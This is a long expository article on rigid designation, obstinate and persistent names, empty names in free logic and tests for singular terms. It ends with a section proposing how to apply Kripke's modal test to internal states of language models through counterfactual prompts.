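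$$\neg\Diamond(Ea \wedge a \neq n) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\Diamond\,\exists x\,(x \neq a \wedge x = n)$$

Here $a$ stands for the object itself, whatever it is like in the imagined situation, and $n$ stands for whatever the term refers to with respect to that situation. "The US president in 1970" fails both requirements, because in a world where Humphrey won, Nixon exists without being the president and someone else is the president.

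Some terms meet only one of the two conditions. Smith (1979), in *Rigid Designation, Scope and Modality*, discusses Michael Slote's example "the being that is identical with Nixon and also a politician". Nobody except Nixon could fit this description, but Nixon could have existed without becoming a politician. In contrast, "Nixon if he exists, and otherwise Humphrey" refers to Nixon in every world that contains him, but to Humphrey in some worlds that don't.

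Ambiguous sentences can also distort the test. "The winner might have lost" is true if it means that the man who won could have lost, but false if it means that someone could have both won and lost the same election. The first meaning is the relevant one, because the test is whether the man who actually won could have failed to be the winner. He could have, so "the winner" isn't rigid. With the second meaning, "the winner" would seem to pass the test, as "Nixon" does.

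Some philosophers thought that this ambiguity could explain rigidity away. They suggested that a name is an ordinary description that always takes wide scope, which means that speakers apply it to the actual world first and then consider what might have happened to the person it fits. Kripke replied that names are also rigid in sentences without words like "might", which don't have this ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a world in which the poet Petrarch dies as an infant. "Petrarch is never famous" correctly describes that world, but "The famous humanist most closely associated with the Italian Renaissance is never famous" doesn't correctly describe any world.

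Recanati (1988), in *Rigidity and Direct Reference*, goes further and argues that wide scope doesn't make a description rigid even in sentences with "might". François Mitterrand was then president of France. Read with wide scope, "The president of France might have been tall" was therefore true if Mitterrand might have been tall. But with respect to a world where Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had won the election, the same sentence is true if Giscard might have been tall, so the relevant person still changes from world to world.

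### Necessary, but discovered by observation

If two rigid terms refer to the same object, they do so in every world where it exists. A true identity statement between them is therefore necessary. Kripke derives this from two principles. One is that everything is necessarily identical to itself:

$$\forall x\,\Box(x = x)$$

The other is Leibniz's law, which states that if $x$ and $y$ are the same object, whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. One thing that is true of $x$ is that it is necessarily identical to $x$. If $y$ is the same object, this must be true of $y$ as well:

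$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(x = y \rightarrow \Box(x = y)\big)$$

Kripke points out that no pair of objects could be a counterexample. Two distinct objects don't satisfy $x = y$, and an object paired with itself satisfies $\Box(x = y)$. (He sets aside the complication that the object might not have existed.) Maunu argues that the derivation fails in the form philosophers often give it, but he accepts the conclusion and thinks a correct argument doesn't need Leibniz's law.

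The formula is about objects, and it doesn't directly apply to sentences that use descriptions. "Hesperus is the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" is true but could have been false, because the description could have fitted Mars, not because Venus could have failed to be Venus. A true identity sentence with rigid terms on both sides, such as "Hesperus is Phosphorus", could not have been false in this way.

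Astronomers needed observations to learn that the evening star, Hesperus, and the morning star, Phosphorus, were the same planet, Venus. Before that, it was reasonable to say that Hesperus might turn out not to be Phosphorus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a theorem that nobody has proved yet. A mathematician can say that it might turn out to be false, but if it is true, it couldn't have been false. People who try to imagine that Hesperus isn't Phosphorus may be imagining a world where some other object appears in the morning sky. Such a world is possible, but Hesperus is still Phosphorus in it, because we use both names to refer to Venus.

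Philosophers disagree more about whether the discovery gave astronomers a new proposition to believe. Direct reference theorists hold that a name contributes only its referent to what a sentence expresses. On their view, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses the same proposition as "Hesperus is Hesperus", which people can know without observing the sky. Kripke declined to take a position on which propositions such sentences express, and the argument that the identity is necessary doesn't depend on the answer.

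### Where a name is used and what it describes

The test relies on the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between a context of use and a circumstance of evaluation. The context of use is the situation in which someone uses a term and the term gets its referent. The circumstance of evaluation is the situation the speaker is describing, which may be imaginary.

Suppose a woman in Chicago says, "It might have snowed here yesterday." The context makes Chicago the referent of "here", and the circumstance is an imagined snowy day. Her sentence is true if it could have snowed in Chicago, even if she might then have stayed in Boston and used "here" for Boston. The word refers to different places when different people use it, but on each occasion it is rigid. Kripke says the same about "this", "I" and "you". He also denies that shared names are a problem for rigidity. The context has to settle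 whether "Aristotle" means the philosopher or the shipping magnate before we can ask whether the name keeps that referent in other worlds.

Branquinho (2003), in *In Defense of Obstinacy*, includes both roles in his description of reference:

$$d \text{, as used in } w^*\text{, refers to } a \text{ with respect to } w$$

The term $d$ gets its referent in $w^*$, which is normally the actual world, and $w$ is the world the speaker is describing. Philosophers often shorten this to "$d$ refers to $a$ with respect to $w$", which is easy to misread as "if people in $w$ used $d$, it would refer to $a$".

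To see why this is a mistake, suppose that in $w$ Obama's parents named him Kenneth, and McCain's parents named their son Barack Obama. When people in $w$ say "Barack Obama", they are talking about McCain. But when we describe $w$ by saying "Barack Obama's parents named him Kenneth", we are talking about Obama. The test is about how we use the name, so the name passes.

If the misreading were correct, no word would be rigid, because people could have used any word for anything. Similarly, Kripke points out that people might have used "two plus two equals four" to mean that seven is even, but nobody concludes from this that two plus two might not have been four. We can also use English to describe a situation in which everyone speaks German.

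### Worlds without the object

The distinction matters even more when the object doesn't exist in the world that someone is describing. If Obama had never been born, nobody could have named him, so no one in that world would use "Obama" to refer to him. This doesn't settle whether *our* name refers to him when we describe that world. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of rigidity according to the answer:

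- An obstinately rigid term refers to its object with respect to every possible world, including those where the object doesn't exist.
- A persistently rigid term refers to its object with respect to every world where the object exists, and to nothing with respect to other worlds.

Kripke makes remarks in favor of both views. In a 1971 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that in a situation without the object "the designator has no referent". But in *Naming and Necessity*, he says that when someone supposes that Hitler had never been born, "Hitler" refers "still rigidly, to something that would not exist" in that situation. In a footnote to the book's later preface, he favors the obstinate view of names but says that these questions deserve a more careful discussion than he gave them.

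Both kinds of term meet the requirement $\neg\Diamond(Ea \wedge a \neq n)$, because it covers only situations where the object exists. Branquinho gets a condition for obstinacy by removing that restriction:

$$\neg\Diamond(a \neq n)$$

A persistent term fails this stronger condition if we count an identity statement as false when one of its terms refers to nothing. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is then false with respect to worlds without Venus, so Hesperus might not have been Hesperus. Defenders of persistence can reply that the identity is still necessary in a weaker sense, because it holds in every world where Hesperus exists. Branquinho thinks this adds unnecessary complications.

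He also compares worlds with times. Someone can say today that Obama was not yet alive in 1950. The speaker is talking about Obama, even though he didn't exist then, because the name gets its referent from the present, not from the time under discussion. Branquinho thinks names work the same way when people discuss worlds where the referent doesn't exist.

The best-known argument for obstinacy concerns sentences that deny that something exists. The dispute over obstinacy is also relevant to whether rigidity can distinguish names from descriptions, since many descriptions pass Kripke's test too.

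### Descriptions that pass the test

"The successor of 2" refers to the number 3 by describing it. The phrase is still rigid, because 3 had to be the successor of 2 and no other number could have been.

Kripke calls a description rigid de facto if it happens to fit the same object in every world. A term is rigid de jure if speakers stipulate that it stands for a single object, whichever situation they are discussing. Kripke thinks names are rigid de jure, but his test can't establish this, because it only compares a term's referents in different worlds and doesn't show why they are the same.

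Recanati distinguishes names from rigid descriptions by what people have to know to understand them. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Michael Lockwood, someone can understand "The cube of 408 has more factors than there are planets" without working out which number it is about. But to understand what a speaker has said with a name, the listener has to know who or what the name refers to. "The cube of 408" and "Nixon" each keep the same referent from world to world, so rigidity does not explain this difference.

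Mathematical descriptions are a special case because mathematical facts couldn't have been different. But philosophers can make almost any description rigid by adding "actual". "The teacher of Alexander" isn't rigid, since someone named Lykos might have taught Alexander the Great instead of Aristotle. With respect to that imagined world, "the teacher of Alexander" refers to Lykos, but "the actual teacher of Alexander" refers to Aristotle, because we first find out who taught Alexander in the actual world and then consider that person in the imagined one.

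People often add "actual" only for emphasis, and then it doesn't have this effect. Branquinho quotes a sentence by the philosopher David Lewis that uses "actually" in both ways: "If Fred ate more, he would actually be fatter than he actually is." Only the second "actually" refers back to the actual world.

Descriptivists can accept Kripke's test by using rigidified descriptions. They can say that "Aristotle" means "the actual teacher of Alexander", or some longer description of the same kind, and that this is why the name is rigid. The modal test doesn't refute this view, but the story of Gödel and Schmidt is still a problem for it. If Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, then "the actual discoverer of the proof" refers to Schmidt while "Gödel" refers to Gödel, so the description and the name differ in meaning even though both are rigid.

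The test also doesn't show whether a term got its referent through a causal connection. Kripke says the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier may have named Neptune before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. If so, he used a description to fix the referent. But the name doesn't mean the same as the description, because even Le Verrier could have said that something might have knocked Neptune off course a million years earlier, and that it would then not have disturbed those orbits.

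The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a term that has a causal connection but isn't rigid. Someone points at an old painting and decides that "Originalowner" will refer, with respect to any world, to whoever first owned the painting in that world. The painting helps fix the referent, much as a baby does at a baptism, but the referent changes from world to world because the speaker stipulated that it should.

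### Can obstinacy identify names?

Branquinho thinks that a stricter version of the modal test can separate names from rigidified descriptions. He argues that names are obstinate, whereas descriptions with "actual" are only persistent, because a description can refer only to something that exists in the world under discussion. The difference appears only if the object is missing, as in the last row of this table:

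| World | "Hesperus", if names are obstinate | "Hesperus", if names are persistent | "The brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" | "The actual brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world | Venus | Venus | Venus | Venus |
| Dust hides Venus, and Mars is brightest | Venus | Venus | Mars | Venus |
| Venus never formed, and Mars is brightest | Venus | Nothing | Mars | Nothing |

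If names are obstinate, "Hesperus is Hesperus" is true even with respect to the world without Venus. "Hesperus is the actual brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" isn't true there, since the description refers to nothing. Branquinho infers that the two sentences differ in truth conditions and therefore in content, and that the name and the description can't mean the same thing.

The argument depends on names being obstinate. Some philosophers hold that they are persistent, in which case the name and the rigidified description have the same referents in every row, and the modal test can't distinguish them. One argument for this view appeals to Kaplan's distinction to claim that a name needs a referent in the world where a speaker uses it, but not in the world the speaker is describing. *An Argument for the Obstinate Rigidity of Proper Names* replies that the content of a name has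 to be available in both worlds, whether or not the object exists in both.

Skrzynski (2017), in *Gappy Propositions and the Nature of Rigidity*, defends persistence differently. Some philosophers think that a sentence with an empty name expresses a proposition with a gap where the object would be. Skrzynski argues that anyone who accepts these gappy propositions should reject obstinacy, but doesn't try to prove that they exist.

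Branquinho also makes the usual assumption that a phrase beginning with "the" can pick out only things that exist in the world under discussion. On another possible treatment, "the" could also pick out things that exist only in other worlds. The rigidified description would then refer to Venus even in worlds where Venus never formed, and it would be as obstinate as any name.

The philosopher Jason Stanley challenges the step from truth conditions to content. "The president came for dinner" and "The actual president came for dinner" seem to assert the same thing, even though they can differ in truth value in other possible worlds. Branquinho replies that they seem alike only when "actual" is used for emphasis, which doesn't make the description rigid. This is a good reply to the example, but people rarely use "actual" in its technical sense outside philosophy, so ordinary intuitions about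 what such sentences assert are weak evidence for either side.

### The same object in another world

Whichever kind of rigidity names have, the test presupposes transworld identity, the idea that one object can exist in several possible worlds. Otherwise, "Nixon" couldn't refer to the same man in the actual world and in one where he lost. Transworld identity doesn't require other worlds to be real places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who treats them as a useful fiction can also accept it, as long as the fiction is about Nixon himself.

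Nixon could have had a different career, opinions and appearance, but we don't need a way to pick him out in another possible world, because we stipulate who is in it. When someone says, "Suppose Nixon had lost," the description of the world already includes Nixon. Kripke thinks that the worry about identifying him comes from imagining a possible world as a foreign country that we observe through a telescope. An observer would see only that a certain man had red hair or had lost an election, and would need a way to recognize him as Nixon.

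Kripke compares this to a school exercise about throwing two dice, A and B. There are 36 possible results, and a total of eleven has a probability of 2/36, because A can show 5 and B 6, or the other way around. Pupils treat these as two results even if the dice look alike, and they never ask how to tell which die is which in an imagined throw. If they described results only by their qualities, as in "one die shows 5 and the other shows 6", they would count 21.

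The same reasoning allows for two possibilities that differ only in which of two identical red balls is on the left. Kripke claims only that we don't have to describe worlds purely by their qualities. He doesn't insist that entire worlds can differ in the way these two possibilities do.

Lewis rejected transworld identity. According to his counterpart theory, each person exists in only one world, and "Humphrey might have won" is true because someone sufficiently similar to Humphrey wins in another world. Kripke objected that Humphrey probably couldn't care less whether someone else, however similar, won. Counterpart theorists can answer that the sentence is still about Humphrey, since the other man matters only because he resembles Humphrey. But they then have to give up the ordinary notion of rigidity, on which the name refers to the same man in both worlds.

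Their strongest reason for doing so comes from cases where rigidity seems to multiply objects. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined someone who makes the two halves of a clay statue separately and then sticks them together, creating a statue, David, and a lump of clay, Lumpl, at the same moment. An explosion later destroys both at once. David and Lumpl are in the same place and made of the same clay for as long as they exist, so it is natural to think they are one object.

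However, if someone had squeezed the clay into a ball, Lumpl would have survived and David would not have. If both names are rigid and David is Lumpl, then David couldn't have existed without being Lumpl, and couldn't have ceased to exist while Lumpl survived. So someone who accepts that the names are rigid seems to have to say that David and Lumpl were two objects in exactly the same place all along.

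Lewis avoids this by letting the name influence which counterparts are relevant. "David" leads us to consider similar statues in other worlds, and "Lumpl" similar lumps. One object can then be both David and Lumpl, and whether "it" could have survived the squeezing depends on which name we use. Many defenders of rigidity instead accept that there are two objects and say that the lump constitutes the statue. Others deny that there is a statue in addition to the clay for "David" to name.

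A related problem arises for Kripke's claim that we can simply stipulate whom we are talking about. When parents name a baby, the baby's body is there too. Anyone who thinks a person is different from her body has to explain why the name refers to the person rather than the body in imagined situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Frank Jackson's remark that this doesn't happen "by magic". The parents could make the name refer to the person by intending to name a person. But then the name would be rigid partly because of the kind of thing they had in mind, and pointing at the baby wouldn't have been enough.

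## Tests that turn on existence

Philosophers have connected names with existence in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some argue that a name still refers to its bearer when people describe a world where the bearer never existed. Others hold that a name without a bearer has no meaning. And some use existence to sort expressions into logical types, so that "Obama" counts as a name partly because "Obama is tall" entails that something is tall.

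### Saying that Hitler does not exist

A name is obstinate if it keeps its referent even with respect to worlds where that referent doesn't exist. The main argument that names are obstinate comes from Kaplan and the philosopher Nathan Salmon, and Branquinho calls it the Argument from Existence. Let $w$ be a world where Hitler was never born.

1. "Hitler does not exist" is true with respect to $w$.
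2. The sentence is true with respect to $w$ only if "Hitler" refers to Hitler with respect to $w$.

It follows that "Hitler" refers to Hitler with respect to a world without him. The name also refers to him with respect to every world where he exists, so it is obstinate.

The first premise is hard to deny. Branquinho supports the second by treating "exists" like any other predicate. "Hitler does not fly" is true if the person the name refers to is not among the things that fly. Similarly, "Hitler does not exist" is true with respect to $w$ if the person the name refers to is not among the things that exist in $w$. That person can only be Hitler.

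Critics object that this requires people to refer to things that don't exist. Branquinho replies that Hitler did exist in the actual world, where people use his name. He contrasts "Hitler" with Salmon's "Noman", a name for the person who would have developed from a particular egg and sperm that never met. If "Noman" refers to anyone, it refers to someone who doesn't exist in the world where people use the name. Someone can therefore accept that "Hitler" is obstinate and still doubt that "Noman" refers.

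Jason Stanley rejects the second premise. He borrows a rule from free logic, which allows names that refer to nothing. Under this rule, a simple sentence containing such a name is false. For example, "Vulcan is a planet" is false because Vulcan, which astronomers once thought lay between Mercury and the sun, does not exist. Stanley suggests that "Hitler" likewise refers to nothing with respect to $w$, so "Hitler exists" is false there and its negation is true.

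The two accounts agree about most sentences when the world under discussion is $w$:

| Sentence | If "Hitler" is obstinate | If "Hitler" is persistent and Stanley's rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler exists | False | False |
| Hitler does not exist | True | True |
| Hitler is alive | False | False |
| Hitler is Hitler | True | False |

The Argument from Existence relies on the sentence "Hitler does not exist", which is true on both accounts and so can't show which one is correct.

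Branquinho replies that Stanley has confused "Hitler" with "Vulcan". "Vulcan" has no referent in the world where we use it, but "Hitler" does. Stanley can accept this difference and still propose that "Hitler" refers to nothing with respect to $w$.

Branquinho also argues that obstinacy makes the theory simpler. If names are obstinate, one rule covers every sentence that applies a predicate $F$ to a name $n$:

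$$Fn \text{ is true at } w \iff \text{the referent of } n \text{ is among the things } F \text{ applies to at } w$$

If names are persistent, the referent also has to exist in $w$. Nothing in $w$ satisfies "does not exist", so the theorist has to read it as the negation of a whole sentence rather than as an ordinary predicate. Branquinho points out that you often can't tell from grammar which predicates are simple and which need this kind of analysis.

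However, his own rule doesn't cover "Vulcan", which has no referent. A complete theory needs another rule for empty names, and extending that rule to "Hitler" with respect to $w$ adds little to the theory. Branquinho regards empty names as a separate problem that most theories share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the choice between kinds of rigidity may make no substantive difference.

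The comparison with times is also disputed. Branquinho argued that a name can refer to someone with respect to a time before that person was born. Stanley thinks the right comparison is with people who don't exist yet, such as "Sally", a name for the first child born in the twenty-second century, and he doubts that anyone can refer to her now. Branquinho answers that Sally doesn't exist at the time when people use her name or at the time they are describing. That makes "Sally" similar to "Noman" and doesn't affect his argument about "Hitler".

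### Does a name need a bearer?

The Argument from Existence starts with a name that has a bearer. According to a view that goes back to Bertrand Russell, every genuine name has a bearer, because a name without one would be meaningless. Philosophers call names that need a bearer to have meaning object-dependent, and Evans called them Russellian.

Rumfitt (2003) explains the reasoning for this view in *Singular Terms and Arithmetical Logicism*. Like Recanati, he holds that understanding a name requires knowing which object it stands for. If there is no object, nobody can know this, so people who use the name only seem to understand it. By contrast, the description "the man who broke the bank at Monte Carlo" would still be meaningful if nobody had broken the bank.

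The name "Vulcan" shows why this view can be hard to accept. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan, but Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained it without one. If both names are object-dependent, astronomers who discussed Vulcan were not saying anything, unlike those who discussed Neptune before anyone had seen it, even though the two discussions would have seemed alike to the people taking part.

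A defender can accept this, since people don't always know whether they have referred to something. Explaining why "Vulcan does not exist" is true is harder. If "Vulcan" is meaningless, the sentence seems meaningless too, but if "Vulcan" has a bearer, the sentence is false. Obstinacy doesn't help, because it lets a name keep a referent it already has, and "Vulcan" never had one.

Evans's solution was to recognize another kind of name, the descriptive name. In his example, people stipulate that "Julius" refers to whoever invented the zip. In *Singular Terms and Reference*, Chrisley places such terms somewhere between descriptions and ordinary names. If a committee invented the zip, "Julius" has no bearer, but people can still understand it. If "Vulcan" is also a descriptive name, "Vulcan does not exist" is true because no planet fits the description.

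### A logic for empty names

In *Names in free logical truth theory*, Sainsbury explains how one theory can include both of Evans's kinds of name. He uses negative free logic, in which every simple sentence with an empty name is false. Classical logic lets us infer "$n$ is $F$" from "Everything is $F$". Free logic also requires the premise that $n$ exists:

$$\forall x\,Fx,\quad \exists x\,(x=n)\quad\vdash\quad Fn$$

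Otherwise, "Everything exists" would entail "Vulcan exists".

The theory needs a basic statement, or axiom, about what each name refers to. For a Russellian name, the axiom can be "'Hesperus' refers to Hesperus". This is a simple sentence, so it is true only if Hesperus exists. For a descriptive name, Evans used a different form:

$$\forall x\,\big(\text{“Julius” refers to } x \;\leftrightarrow\; x = \text{Julius}\big)$$

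Suppose there is no Julius. Then "$x$ = Julius" is false whatever $x$ is, so the axiom implies that "Julius" doesn't refer to anything. This is correct, so the axiom is true even though the name is empty. A theorist can therefore state what the name means without assuming that it has a bearer.

The difference between the axioms disappears when we derive the truth conditions of whole sentences from them. "Hesperus is visible" is true if and only if Hesperus is visible, and "Julius is tall" is true if and only if Julius is tall. In free logic, neither statement implies that the name has a bearer, so truth conditions in this form don't show whether a name is object-dependent.

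Sainsbury restores the difference on Evans's behalf with an extra rule about how to report what people say. With a Russellian name, we can report that Hesperus is such that the speaker said it was visible, which implies that Hesperus exists. With a descriptive name, we can report only that the speaker said that Julius was tall, which doesn't imply that Julius exists.

Sainsbury thinks natural languages contain neither kind of name. Even if people introduce "Julius" with a description, they may later suspect that Julius only posed as the inventor of the zip, or that he got the credit because a historian copied something down wrongly. These suspicions would be contradictory if "Julius" still meant whoever invented the zip. Nothing in the name's history guarantees that it has a bearer, either. Sainsbury thinks most ordinary names likewise have no fixed description and no guaranteed bearer.

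Sainsbury then has to explain what different people's uses of an empty name have in common. Evans thought it had to be either an object or a description. Sainsbury suggests it can be a shared practice like Kripke's chain of use, in which each link would preserve the name's reference if it had any. The chain for "Vulcan" leads back to an act of naming, but not to a planet. Sainsbury also uses this idea to answer Evans's argument about Madagascar. In his view, there were two successive practices, one for part of the mainland and one for the island, and neither changed its referent.

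Sainsbury suspects that Evans overlooked this option because he expected too much of thinkers. Evans imagined someone who had seen two similar steel balls and then, through amnesia, forgotten everything about one of them. Evans denied that this person could be thinking about one ball in particular, because nothing the person could do would show which one. If causal history or membership in a practice can determine a referent, the thinker doesn't need to be able to show which object it is.

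Negative free logic also has difficulties. "Le Verrier looked for Vulcan" seems true, but negative free logic makes it false if it is a simple sentence, because Vulcan does not exist. A defender can reply that "looked for" is a complex predicate that means something like "tried to find". This reply, like Stanley's defense of persistence, depends on being able to tell which predicates are simple.

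Free logic shows that we can consistently treat empty names as meaningful, but not that any actual name is both empty and meaningful. The best evidence that some names are both is that people discovered Vulcan doesn't exist and can say so. Anyone who thinks all names are object-dependent has to explain what those people discovered without relying on the content of "Vulcan".

### Telling names from "nobody"

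The logician Gottlob Frege explained objects as the things that singular terms can refer to. Singular terms include names and phrases like "the number of Jupiter's moons". On this approach, we can't identify singular terms by first checking whether they refer to objects, so the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed identifying them by the inferences they allow.

The philosophers Bob Hale and Crispin Wright use tests of this kind to argue that numbers exist. They hold that "3" behaves like a singular term in "3 + 5 = 8", and that the sentence couldn't be true if its singular terms referred to nothing. Since the sentence is true, they conclude that the number 3 must exist.

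Heck (2002), in *What Is a Singular Term?*, discusses Dummett's three inferences. If "Obama is tall" is true, something is tall. If Obama is tall and Obama is thin, something is both. And if Obama is such that he is tall or thin, then Obama is tall or Obama is thin. Words like "somebody" can take the place of "Obama" in these sentences, but each of them fails at least once:

| Expression $t$ | From "$t$ is $F$" to "something is $F$" | From "$t$ is $F$" and "$t$ is $G$" to "something is $F$ and $G$" | From "$t$ is such that it is $F$ or $G$" to "$t$ is $F$ or $t$ is $G$" |
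|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Somebody | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| Everybody | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Nobody | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

For example, one person may be in Paris and another in Rome without anybody being in both. Everybody is an adult or a child, but it isn't true that everybody is an adult or that everybody is a child. And if nobody is ten feet tall, we can't conclude that something is.

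The inference to "something is $F$" also fails for real names. "Vulcan does not exist" is true, but it doesn't follow that something does not exist. Heck therefore drops this requirement. He thinks the point of Dummett's tests is that, for a singular term, it makes no difference whether "and" and "or" connect whole sentences or just predicates. "Obama is tall and thin" is equivalent to "Obama is tall and Obama is thin". But "Nobody is tall and thin" can be true even if many people are tall, so it doesn't entail "Nobody is tall". Heck's version uses this difference to rule out "nobody" without mentioning existence.

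"Something" causes a different problem, because it doesn't always stand for an individual. From "Undetected murders are rare", we can infer that something is rare, but no particular murder is rare. Dummett's remedy was to ask for more detail. The question "Which undetected murders are rare?" is grammatical, but anyone who asks it has misunderstood the sentence. An expression that leads to such questions isn't functioning as a singular term.

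Ordinary predicates also pass these tests in some sentences, so Heck and Hale use Aristotle's idea that qualities have opposites but individual things do not. The opposite of "white" is "not white", which is also a predicate. Heck tries to construct an opposite for "Socrates" by stipulating that "#Socrates is $F$" is true whenever "Socrates is $F$" is false. Suppose Socrates is tall but not thin. Then "#Socrates is tall and thin" is true, because Socrates isn't both. But "#Socrates is tall" is false, so "#Socrates is tall and #Socrates is thin" is also false. "#Socrates" therefore doesn't behave like a singular term, whereas "not white" behaves like a predicate.

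### Cases that the tests get wrong

Rumfitt found a counterexample to Hale's version of Dummett's tests. The phrase "some even prime number" passes all three tests, but it is no more a singular term than "some odd prime number" is. Because 2 is the only even prime, if some even prime number is Fred's favorite number and some even prime number is Mary's, then something must be the favorite of both.

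Hale could say that the conclusion follows from arithmetic and not from logic alone. Rumfitt replies that we can't identify the purely logical inferences until we know which expressions are singular terms, which the tests are supposed to tell us. Hale could also use the Aristotelian test to exclude "some even prime number". But then "some odd prime number" and "some even prime number" would fail to be singular terms for completely different reasons, which Rumfitt finds incredible.

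Heck counts an inference as valid if speakers routinely accept it. This might avoid the counterexample, but only by making an expression's logical category depend on how much arithmetic people know.

In *Singular terms revisited* (2016), Schwartzkopff finds that the most developed versions of both the inferential and the Aristotelian tests misclassify clear cases, and he proposes revisions that he thinks classify them correctly. In *Singular Terms for Numbers?* (2019), he argues that the tests don't support treating "two" as a singular term in sentences like "Two is even", so even good tests may not give Hale and Wright what they want.

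Rumfitt argues that inferences alone can't settle whether a term stands for an object. In his reading, Frege also required that people could know whether two terms stand for the same object. For example, a waiter can know that the number of forks is the number of knives by checking that there are as many forks as knives. Explaining how people know such identities usually requires saying something about the objects, so Rumfitt regards a classification based on inferences as provisional.

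Some philosophers, called predicativists, deny that names are singular terms. As Rohls (2026) explains in *Names and Predicates*, they point to sentences such as "There are two or three Marys in my class", where "Mary" seems to mean "person named Mary". Rohls rejects predicativism and argues that names can work both as singular terms and as predicates. If he is right, a test can classify only particular uses of a name, so "Mary" may be a singular term in "Mary is tall" but not in the sentence about the class.

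### From logical category to referent

The inferential tests establish at most an expression's logical category, so a word can pass them without referring to anything. In negative free logic, "Vulcan is a planet" entails "Something is a planet", because the first sentence couldn't be true unless Vulcan existed. Hale and Wright accept that singular terms can be empty, which is why they also appeal to the truth of "3 + 5 = 8". Even this step is controversial. Rumfitt reports that the philosopher Harold Hodes accepts that numerals pass the tests but denies that their function is to refer to objects. Hale also designed the tests for Frege's broad category, which includes both names and descriptions, so they don't distinguish between the two.

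Object-dependence would establish more. If "Homer" is meaningful and object-dependent, then Homer existed, though this doesn't tell us who he was. But scholars who doubt that Homer existed can't settle the question this way, because whether the name is meaningful in the required sense depends on whether he existed.

The Argument from Existence assumes that the name has a bearer. If it succeeds, it shows that the name still refers to that bearer when people describe a world in which the bearer does not exist.

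## Applying the modal and existence tests to a network

Kripke's test for names relies on people's understanding of sentences. English speakers can judge whether Nixon could have failed to be Nixon, but nobody has intuitions about whether Obama could have failed to be whatever neuron 10941 stands for. To apply the test to a network, an experimenter needs a counterpart to an imagined situation and a way to find out which individual an internal state picks out in that situation.

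### Four things an experimenter can change

An experimenter can change the wording around a name, the hypothetical facts given to the network, its training texts, or one of its activations. Only changing the hypothetical facts corresponds to the modal test.

Changing the wording of an input tests whether a network uses the same vehicle for many inputs. Yona and colleagues misspelled and translated names. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained probes to detect familiar names in Polish questions, then replaced the Polish for "Who is" with English. The probes worked almost as well. But none of these changes affects who taught whom or who won an election, so they can't distinguish a state for Aristotle from a state for whoever taught Alexander the Great.

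"Suppose that Xenocrates had taught Alexander" describes a different circumstance of evaluation. It doesn't change the model's history with the name "Aristotle", just as imagining Nixon losing an election doesn't change what people mean by their words.

Changing the training texts alters the context of use. If a second network learned from texts written in a world where Xenocrates taught Alexander, studying its states would be like studying what people in that world mean by "Aristotle". That misreads the modal test in a way that would make no word rigid.

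When Yona and colleagues activated the Obama neuron at a placeholder, the effect was more like putting a different word into the sentence, since changing an activation doesn't describe a situation. They varied the wording and the activations but never asked the model to suppose different facts, so their results fit both "Obama" and "the 44th president" as readings of the neuron.

### Xenocrates in Aristotle's place

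Aristotle, who taught Alexander, was born in Stagira. Xenocrates, another Greek philosopher of the time, was born in Chalcedon. An experimenter could write "Suppose that Xenocrates, not Aristotle, had taught Alexander. Where was X born?" and place the state under test at X, as Yona and colleagues did with their neurons. The model's answer depends on how the state picks someone out. The table gives the predictions for this wording and for one that mentions the three men in a different order.

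| The state works like | "Suppose that Xenocrates, not Aristotle, had taught Alexander" | "Suppose that Alexander's teacher had been Xenocrates, not Aristotle" |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Aristotle" | Stagira | Stagira |
| "The teacher of Alexander" | Chalcedon | Chalcedon |
| "The actual teacher of Alexander" | Stagira | Stagira |
| A pointer to the second person mentioned | Stagira | Chalcedon |

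Without the supposition, the answer in the first three rows would be Stagira. With it, the plain description picks out Xenocrates, so the test distinguishes it from the name. The positional pointer gives the same answer as the name in the first wording and as the plain description in the second, so the experimenter has to vary the word order as well as the facts.

Birthplace is a good choice because changing Alexander's teacher wouldn't change where either philosopher was born. A question about where X worked would be less useful, since Aristotle might never have gone to the Macedonian court if someone else had taught Alexander. The experimenter also has to check first that the model can correctly report where Xenocrates was born.

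The test can't distinguish the name "Aristotle" from "the actual teacher of Alexander", because both refer to Aristotle in every situation where he exists, however the experimenter words the supposition.

### Telling a label from a rigidified description

Branquinho describes a difference between names and descriptions that might show up in a network. On his view, whatever fixes a name's referent is not used again when people use the name to talk about other situations. A description's referent has to be determined again for each situation, even if the description contains "actual".

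If names are obstinate, a situation in which the object is missing, such as "Suppose that Aristotle had never been born," might show this, but it is hard to find a question that would reveal the difference. Nobody in that situation has Aristotle's birthplace, and "Does X exist?" should get the answer "no" either way. "Is X Aristotle?" should get different answers, but philosophers disagree about what they are, and a model's reply might only reflect which philosophers' work was in its training data.

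A more promising approach is to change what the model represents as true. If it represented Xenocrates as Alexander's teacher, a state that worked through "the actual teacher of Alexander" would lead it to Chalcedon, while a label for Aristotle would still lead it to Stagira. Alternatively, the researcher could suppress the model's stored information about who taught Alexander, which should stop the description from working but leave the label intact.

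This is closer to Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt than to his modal test, because it concerns mistakes about the actual world. The answer "Chalcedon" would show only that the model picks out an individual through a description, not that the state referred to Xenocrates. Aristotle did teach Alexander, so "the actual teacher of Alexander" refers to Aristotle whatever the model represents as true.

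Stating the false fact in a prompt may not make a model believe it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B false statements and used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they favor. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output well above their usual level. The unmodified model sometimes went along with a false statement, but it almost always said that the statement came from the prompt.

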